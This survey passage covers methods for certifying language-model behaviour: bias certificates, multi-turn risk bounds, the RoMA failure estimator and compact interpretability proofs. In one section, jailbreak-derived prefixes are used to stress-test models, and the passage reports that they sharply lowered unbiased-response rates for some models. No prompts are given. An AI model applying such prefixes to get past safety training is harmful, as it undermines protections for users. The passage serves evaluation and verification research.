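In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) bounded the probability that a model treats demographic groups alike. They took prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as "woman" or "man", added the same random prefix to each, and used a program to compare the responses. One kind of prefix was a string of random tokens. Another mixed instructions from known jailbreaks, which are prompts people have written to get around a model's safety training. Each certificate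 used 50 samples and took one to two minutes. The table gives the average bounds on the probability of unbiased responses for 250 sets of prompts about professions.

| Model | Random-token prefix | Mixed-jailbreak prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% to 100% | 92% to 100% |
| GPT-4 | 92% to 100% | 80% to 96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 92% to 100% | 60% to 83% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% to 100% | 22% to 42% |

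Without a prefix, all four models gave unbiased responses at least 99% of the time, so an ordinary test would have missed the differences in the last column. But the method can't certify good behaviour to a high standard, because even if all 50 samples are unbiased, the lower limit is only 93%. The certificates are more informative about bad behaviour, as with Mistral-7B.

Chaudhary and colleagues describe their guarantees as average-case, because the prefixes aren't the worst ones possible. The guarantees also apply to the verdicts of the program that detects bias, which agreed with human judges in 76% of cases. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops statistical certificates that use human-labelled responses to allow for an imperfect judge. Any bias in those labels carries over to the certificate, and the paper warns against relying on statistical certificates alone when the stakes are high.

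Researchers have extended this approach to conversations. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, 2025) certified lower bounds on the risk of catastrophic responses, which reached 70% for the worst model. An upper bound is harder to obtain because small risks add up over many turns. If a certificate shows only that each turn is safe with probability at least 99%, multiplying over 50 turns gives a guarantee of about 61%. To slow this decline, *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups conversation states with similar embeddings into "modes" and bounds the risk within each mode and in the moves between them.

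### Estimating rare failures from a curve

RoMA, the sampling method that Levy and colleagues apply to language models, works on models used as classifiers. It records the model's confidence in the runner-up label for each random variant of an input, rather than just counting failures. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it applies a standard transformation and checks again. It uses the fitted distribution to estimate how often the runner-up would win.

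Suppose the runner-up's scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the label changes at 0.5. This threshold is five standard deviations above the average, so the curve implies about 3 failures in 10 million variants. Zero failures in 1,000 samples would show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%.

The estimate is accurate only if the fitted curve is accurate far from the average, where there are hardly any samples to check it. Suppose that one variant in 10,000 contains a word that raises the runner-up's score to 0.9. A sample of 1,000 misses all such variants about 90% of the time. The curve then appears to fit well, but the estimated failure rate is about 350 times too low.

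Levy and colleagues compared RoMA's estimates with the true failure rates from Exact Count. On the six small networks where Exact Count finished, the estimates were within one percentage point of the true rates. RoMA took about 8 minutes per network, and Exact Count took between 4 minutes and an hour. On a seventh small network and five ACAS Xu tasks, where Exact Count ran out of time, RoMA returned estimates within 16 minutes, but there was no exact result to compare them with.

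This is weak evidence about rare failures, because the six networks failed on between 11% and 95% of inputs. At such rates, counting the failures in 10,000 random inputs would usually be about as accurate. An error of one percentage point in the estimated failure rate would be far too large for a network that fails once in a million inputs.

The language model in the main experiments was BERT, with 110 million parameters, trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. Levy and colleagues tested two versions on variants of sentences with similar words substituted. The variants' scores passed a normality test for 82% of the sentences with one version and 75% with the other. For typing errors, the scores failed the test even after the transformation, so the method's guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still close. For the better version, sampling suggested that 94.44% of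 the variants kept the right label, and testing every single-character replacement in all 1,821 sentences gave 94.61%. That exhaustive test doesn't depend on the scores being normally distributed.

### Proofs from a model's internal workings

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's weights and internal values to work out what algorithm the network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a model's algorithm to prove lower bounds on its accuracy over all possible inputs.

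They trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. Each model had a single layer with one attention head and no feed-forward network. The models learned to give larger numbers much more attention and copy whichever number gets the most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4, so a number 10 below the largest gets about 4 millionths of the largest number's weight.

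There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a program can prove the exact accuracy by trying them all. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the input 10, 50, 30, 20, it is enough to check simpler inputs such as 10, 50, 10, 20 and 30, 50, 30, 20, which contain at most three different numbers. If the model outputs 50 for all these simpler inputs, it must also output 50 for the original. The saving grows with the length of the input, since ten numbers give about 10^18 possible inputs but still only about 64^3 combinations of three numbers.

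Bounding parts of the model separately makes the proofs even shorter. These proofs assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that hurt accuracy most. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof method | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
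| Bound parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding the bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method needs about 4 million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The third cuts the number of operations by another factor of 16 but loses 25 points. Like interval arithmetic, the third method partly ignores that different parts of the model depend on the same input. Gross and colleagues also found that among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful explanation gave tighter bounds.

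The main obstacle to extending this to larger models is that the weights contain many small deviations from the simple algorithm, which look like random noise and which the explanation leaves out. Suppose a layer adds up 4,096 numbers, each with an unexplained error of plus or minus 0.01. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the sum is off by about 0.64. A proof that can't show why they cancel has to allow for an error of about 41, which is 64 times as large. As with interval bounds, the excess compounds from layer to layer.

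This happened even in the one-layer models. The table of attention scores is the product of several matrices, and a single simple pattern explains nearly all of it. Gross and colleagues could simplify the finished table with little error, but when they simplified each matrix separately to save computation, their bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in a neural network. They suggest that an estimate of typical behavior could replace the worst-case proof, but that would no longer be a guarantee.

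Later work has used compact proofs mostly to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) names two follow-ups, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), and treats compact proofs as a way to measure how accurate and simple an explanation is.

### Whether AI-written proofs remove the obstacle

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents had taken 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. Earlier that year, *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) described an agent called Gauss that verified the solution of two sphere-packing problems in about 200,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. If agents can write proofs on this scale, they might also be able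 to write proofs about language models.

The main obstacle for language models is often the lack of a formal statement to prove, not a shortage of people to write proofs. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN already generate proofs automatically. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that AI provers usually start from a fixed statement and search for its proof. *Turing Agent* (2026) points out that research-level work also involves defining the concepts and checking that the definitions match the source. For harm, there is no agreed source to check a definition against.

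The mathematical projects also had human proofs to follow. Gauss worked from a plan people had prepared for one of its sphere-packing problems, and from the original paper for the other. Nobody has written down why a trained language model behaves as it does. An agent would have to discover the reason, and if Gross and colleagues are right about noise, a short proof may not exist.

The statement would also be huge, because a theorem about a particular model has to include its weights. At two bytes each, 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as 200,000 lines of ordinary length. The practical approach is to prove once that a bounding program is sound for every network of a certain kind, and then run the program on the weights. Gross and colleagues divide their proofs this way. AI agents could help prove the program sound and check a verifier's code for the bugs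 that lead to false proofs. They wouldn't tighten a loose bound or shorten the program's running time unless they also found a better method.

Extra labour could matter most in finding better methods. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for a one-layer model, and agents could search for explanations of larger models on a scale that people can't. It is unknown whether this would work. *VALG* (2026) describes AI-assisted proofs of general theorems about machine learning, such as how fast the error of a regression method falls as the amount of data grows. These proofs don't establish how any particular trained network behaves.

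For some tasks, it is enough to verify the network's output instead of the network itself. When a language model writes a proof in Lean, the checker accepts or rejects the proof regardless of how the model produced it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies this idea to systems that contain language models. A certificate shows that an output meets a stated specification, provided the information from the machine-learned parts is correct. For example, it could prove that a total is the sum of the amounts a model extracted from a set of invoices, but not that the model read the invoices correctly.
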